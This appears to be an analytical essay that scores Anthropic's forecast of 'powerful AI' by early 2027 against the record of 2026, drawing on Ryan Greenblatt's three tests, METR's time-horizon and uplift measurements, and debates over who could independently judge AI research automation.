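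After the deadline passed, Greenblatt judged that the forecast hadn't come true, though he called the situation "somewhat complicated". Amodei has said that it did come true at Anthropic and some other companies. They disagree partly because Amodei never specified whose code he meant. If he meant all code written anywhere, he was almost certainly wrong. Even in June 2026, he claimed only that AI was writing "most of the code at major AI companies", which is a lower share of a much smaller total.

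Whether the forecast came true for Anthropic alone depends on what counts as code. Greenblatt thought AI was probably writing more than half of the code that Anthropic's engineers added to its permanent codebase, and a larger share of the scripts they ran once and threw away. Counting the scripts brings the total closer to 90%. Amodei's words most naturally refer to code in general, and on that reading the forecast missed its deadline. But he was right that AI would soon write most of the code at companies like his.

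Greenblatt's more interesting complaint is that the share of code written by AI is a poor measure. Anthropic's employees reported that Claude was making them only 20 to 40% faster when it was already writing much of their code. Amodei partly anticipated this when he told his CFR audience that programmers would still have to decide what to build, how the parts should fit together and whether a design was secure. He also distinguished, in a footnote to his January 2026 essay, between writing all the code and doing a software engineer's whole job, which includes testing and managing the computers that run the software. So even if his prediction about code had come true without dispute, it would have shown little about how close powerful AI was.

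### The five-to-ten-year clock

*Machines of Loving Grace* dates its predictions from the arrival of powerful AI, not by calendar year. Amodei guessed that powerful AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. The advances he lists include preventing Alzheimer's disease, eliminating most cancer and doubling the human lifespan to about 150. People would have to agree on when powerful AI arrived before they could say when these predictions should have come true.

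The ten years would end in late 2036 if powerful AI arrived at the end of 2026, and in mid-2038 if it arrived in mid-2028. If cancer is still common in 2037, a critic who uses the first date would count the prediction as wrong, while a defender who uses the second would say there is a year left. The defender could also argue that an AI that hasn't cured cancer was never powerful AI, but the prediction can't fail if cures are what prove that powerful AI has arrived. A judge therefore has to date the arrival from what the AI can do, before the medical results come in.

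Economic figures do not help much in fixing the date. In another footnote from January 2026, Amodei explained that many of the social effects of powerful AI may come a few years after the technology. He can therefore expect AI "more capable than everyone" within 1–2 years while allowing 1–5 years for it to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs. In the interview that Fortune reported, he was similarly unsure how many years would pass before the trillions in revenue followed. The delay is plausible, since companies take time to adopt new tools, but it means an ordinary-looking economy is not strong evidence against powerful AI.

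We can test the arrival date and the ten-year timeline together. Amodei was almost certain that powerful AI would exist by the end of 2030, and the medical advances should follow within ten years. If most cancer remains at the end of 2040, at least one of the two claims was wrong, even if nobody can agree which. The test is slow, though, and Amodei expected the details of his medical list to be wrong anyway.

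### Has the singularity begun?

Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told the International Monetary Fund in October 2026 that "the singularity is here", which could be taken to mean that powerful AI had arrived. If he meant that, then in his opinion the forecast came true more than two months before its deadline.

The definition Clark used could suggest that reading, but the rest of his speech claimed much less. He quoted the writer Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 described much faster progress "when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress". Such intelligence, if it exceeded that of humans across most fields, would have at least the first property of powerful AI. Elsewhere in the speech, Clark spoke of the "first signs" that AI may be capable of science at the frontier, and said that AI was "contributing to its own development", which is well short of taking that work over. In his introduction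 to the published text, he placed the world in the "early stages" of the singularity.

In the speech, Clark also placed the closest thing to a country of geniuses in the future. According to a Chinese profile of him, 字母榜's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026), he contrasted today's roughly ten million human researchers with a billion virtual scientists who might exist one day. A Chinese news report, 财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), adds that he thought AI was still under human control and that a few years remained to build safeguards. A few months earlier, when pressed on the podcast Wisdom of Crowds, he had named 2028 as the year AI might start designing its own successors.

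Amodei uses "singularity" differently from Clark. In his 2024 essay, "the Singularity" is the idea that AI would transform the world in seconds or days, which he rejected as false. Powerful AI could exist for years without a singularity of that kind. Clark uses the word for a process of speeding up, which can begin before powerful AI exists because it has no obvious first day. Clark's statement is good evidence that an Anthropic founder thinks AI progress has entered a new phase, but it doesn't imply that powerful AI has arrived.

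## Running a full test against the record of 2026

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research devised the most detailed test of Anthropic's forecast. In November 2025 he replaced Amodei's six properties with three kinds of work that powerful AI should be able to do, and set a date for checking them. He also described what would have to happen in 2026 for powerful AI to arrive in March 2027. His description can now be compared with the record, since 2026 is nearly over.

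### The three tests

1. AI research. AI can do all or nearly all of the work of improving AI, at least about as fast as human researchers would. People may still settle an occasional question about priorities, as long as this doesn't hold the work up much.
2. Other research. In most relevant scientific fields, AI can do virtually all the remote research work of almost any single company or laboratory.
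3. Office work. AI can do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

Greenblatt doesn't require AI to replace everybody at once, because there might not be enough computing power. He does expect there to be enough for AI to do perhaps a quarter or more of the remote office work in America.

Greenblatt infers the tests from Amodei's definition, which never mentions running a laboratory or a company but sets a high standard of ability and specifies the number and speed of the copies. If millions of copies each surpassed a Nobel laureate and worked at ten times human speed, it would be odd if they couldn't replace the staff of one AI company. The inference is strongest for AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers, and Greenblatt treats that test as the minimum the forecast implies. He expects the other two tests to be messier and slower to judge, since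 an AI may need time to learn what a particular job requires.

By his rule, the forecast is clearly false if AI obviously can't do any of the three at the start of July 2027. This is generous to Anthropic, because the forecast would not be clearly false if AI could do most office work but not AI research, even though Amodei's definition requires all six properties at once.

### What 2026 should have looked like

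Greenblatt knew of no Anthropic predictions for early 2026 apart from Amodei's about code, so he constructed some for the company. He started from *AI 2027*, a published scenario in which AI speeds up its own development, and judged that it reaches powerful AI in September 2027. Anthropic's date for powerful AI was six months earlier than that, and the real world seemed about four months behind the scenario, so he had to fit 27 months of the scenario into 17.

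| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Starting point |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Usually completes two-week tasks; usually succeeds at writing efficient software to run a large model on Amazon's chips |
| September 2026 | 5 times | Usually completes tasks that take many months |
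| December 2026 | None given | Does all or nearly all research engineering |
| February 2027 | None given | Does all or nearly all AI research |
| March 2027 | None given | Powerful AI exists |

A fivefold speed-up means AI is as valuable to the company as having all its research engineers think, type and talk five times faster. This measure covers the whole job, including meetings and design, so it differs from the amount of code they produce.

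Greenblatt himself expected much less. He thought December 2026 would look roughly like the table's entry for March 2026, with engineers about 1.75 times faster and AI usually completing tasks nearly a day long. He put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

Greenblatt's main reason was a trend measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. The trend pointed to a horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026, or 3 hours if the model had to succeed 80% of the time. Greenblatt guessed that horizons on real tasks inside AI companies would be half as long, so the 16 hours became 8, or one working day.

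He also expected the last few missing skills to take a long time, and thought powerful AI might arrive one to four years after the automation of engineering. Much faster progress would probably require the kind of breakthrough he thought happens about once a decade. He still allowed for a break in the trend, giving a 15% chance that engineers would be working more than ten times faster by the end of 2026.

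### How long a task can AI finish?

On METR's own tasks, AI was ahead of the trend early in the year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 already had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to challenge the model.

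METR responded by adding longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and added in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the rate of doubling changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, since a plausible systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. So METR's data are better evidence that AI is improving exponentially than that it has reached a time horizon of any particular number of hours.

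Results from inside the companies are much lower. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. Greenblatt had expected AI to manage about half of the tasks that take nearly a day. The agents also failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running a trained model efficiently. In Greenblatt's timeline, AI was supposed to succeed at similar work more often than not by June.

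The gap is wider at higher reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the companies' figures with an extrapolation that converts general benchmark scores into METR's time horizons. The extrapolation gives 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes for the companies' agents at 80% success. Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible. If a fifth of the tasks in a company's records were too badly specified for anybody to complete, even a perfect AI would only just reach 80%. The objection weakens the comparison less at around 50% success, where OpenAI's agents still fell short of Greenblatt's modest expectation.

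METR's tasks have clear answers that a program can check, while work inside a company often depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR tested models on judgement by asking them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

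The way developers train the models probably explains part of this weakness. Much of the progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. According to Newsroom America, this method is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction.

### Code, engineers and progress

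Anthropic's most striking figures are for the amount of code its staff produce. In his October speech, Clark said its researchers produce "almost 10 times" as much as they did during the company's first four years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the increase at 8 times per engineer per day for the second quarter of 2026, and warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The warning is sensible, because an engineer who asks an AI for five versions of a program and keeps one produces a lot of code but may save only an hour.

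Evidence on how much faster the engineers work is weaker. The LessWrong user wunan discusses an Anthropic system card (the report that accompanies a new model) in which heavy users of the model reported a median speed-up of 2 times and a mean above 3. According to the same discussion, these numbers, taken at face value, would put progress ahead of Greenblatt's aggressive timeline. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) cited research on the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys, recommended a larger sample, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative response.

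An experiment avoids some of these problems. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use either Opus 4.6 or a newer Anthropic model, Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of working time to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

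This compares two models, so the speed-up over working without AI is probably larger. If Opus 4.6 alone made people 1.3 times faster, Fable 5 would make them about 2.3 times faster. But the task has a clear score, which suits AI, and it is only part of an engineer's job. If AI made half of the job 2.3 times faster and didn't help with the rest, the whole job would go only 1.4 times faster. A reasonable guess for late 2026 is a speed-up of 1.5 to 3 times. That is consistent with Greenblatt's expectation and well short of the 5 times that his timeline required by September.

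The best evidence on overall progress comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. The Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 5 November 2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The finding covers only "well specified tasks".

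METR based the estimate on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods of analysis, and was 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration.

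This is the strongest evidence against Greenblatt's picture. If AI accounts for 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Greenblatt had guessed that making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, which is the same increase. By his own conversion, Anthropic's engineers would be working about ten times faster, and nothing else in the record supports that.

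His conversion was probably somewhat too pessimistic, since AI may also speed up parts of research other than engineering. The benchmarks probably also exaggerate progress somewhat, because they favour the checkable tasks at which AI improves fastest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four general measures by April and attributed it to reasoning models, so some real acceleration is probably happening outside Anthropic too.

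### The score in December 2026

| Measure | Timeline for March 2027 | Greenblatt's own expectation for end of 2026 | Record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success | No separate figure | 16 hours | About 12 hours by March, and rising | Probably ahead of Greenblatt |
| Tasks inside companies, 50% success | Many months by September | Nearly a day | 46% success on two-to-four-hour research tasks at OpenAI | Behind both |
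| Speed-up of engineers | 5 times by September | 1.75 times | Perhaps 1.5 to 3 times | Close to Greenblatt |
| Overall AI progress | Substantially faster by December | Little faster | About twice as fast at Anthropic on well-specified tasks | Ahead of Greenblatt |
| Research engineering | AI does virtually all of it by December | AI helps, but people remain necessary | People remain necessary | Behind the timeline |

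The three tests are easier to score. AI clearly does not yet do virtually all AI research. Chan and Huamani report that METR understood that AI at Anthropic could not yet make major contributions to the core of model training without human help. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reported that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People there still set the priorities and judge the results. OpenAI's March 2028 target for automating AI research falls eight months after Greenblatt's deadline.

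The most direct evidence on other research and office work comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch is one small employer with unusually demanding work, so this doesn't rule out the models succeeding at most office jobs. But AI that could virtually replace the research staff of almost any company should be able to meet Epoch's standard.

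AI therefore fails the AI research test today and very probably fails the other two. The forecast is not yet false, because Greenblatt's deadline is almost seven months away. Anthropic also never promised to meet the markers for 2026, which Greenblatt reconstructed by assuming fairly smooth progress. He wrote that if AI had matched the timeline through June, he would have raised his estimate from 6% to only about 15%. AI fell short on task length and probably on engineer speed, so powerful AI by mid-2027 still looks very unlikely. The main reason for caution is that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, and Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" of AI contributing to model training on its own.

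### Is this a fair test?

Greenblatt's tests are an outsider's reading of Amodei. He invited corrections, and Anthropic could reasonably dispute the tests. Amodei's clause on autonomy requires only what a smart employee could do on a task lasting weeks. Running an AI laboratory means keeping a research programme on course for years, which many smart employees couldn't do. An AI might therefore satisfy the clause but fail the AI research test.

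The best answer is that Amodei also described millions of copies collaborating as people do. People who couldn't run a laboratory alone run one together, so a "country of geniuses" made up of these copies ought to be able to staff one. Anyone who still objects would have to explain what the copies lack.

The tests also measure what AI can do, not how widely people use it. That suits Amodei's forecast, since he expected people to keep their jobs for a while after AI crossed the threshold, but it can make the evidence hard to interpret. If a person steers 88% of code changes, the AI may be unable to work alone, or the company may prefer not to let it. AI research is the best place to look for evidence of capability because the companies have a strong incentive to automate it as soon as they can.

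In September, Chan and Huamani report, Amodei called on the industry to improve AI more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. If companies did so and July 2027 passed without powerful AI, his forecast would still have failed, but the failure would be weaker evidence that he had misjudged the technology.

### Who could judge?

Greenblatt trusted employees of AI companies to judge the AI research test. They see unreleased models and know how much help those models need, but they also have a stake in the answer, particularly at Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR did its work.

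Anthropic's own reports show why its word alone isn't enough. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave an estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures, which makes "not yet by a factor of 2" a poor summary. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

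METR is the most promising outside judge. It takes no payment from the companies, though it accepts free use of their models. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), it has had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But the public can't check its reasoning in full. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. Naam calls this irresponsible and argues that Anthropic should publish figures as detailed as OpenAI's. METR's access is voluntary, but Amodei has proposed a law that would require qualified outsiders to test advanced models, including for their ability to automate AI research.

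The redactions matter less for Greenblatt's test than for estimates of acceleration, because a judge can recognise that people are still necessary without measuring how much they contribute. Even with months of access, METR could not say with confidence whether Anthropic's progress had sped up by 1.3 times or 3 times. It had much less trouble reporting that AI was not yet doing the most important parts of model training alone.

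Greenblatt supplied a list of abilities and a date, but named no judge. Anyone turning his test into a question for a public forecasting site would have to add a judge and a rule for unreleased models. One workable version would have METR, or another evaluator with similar access, judge whether any company's AI could continue the company's research at the usual pace for three months if nearly all the human researchers stopped work. The evaluator could base its answer on records of how often people had to step in, so the researchers wouldn't actually have to stop.
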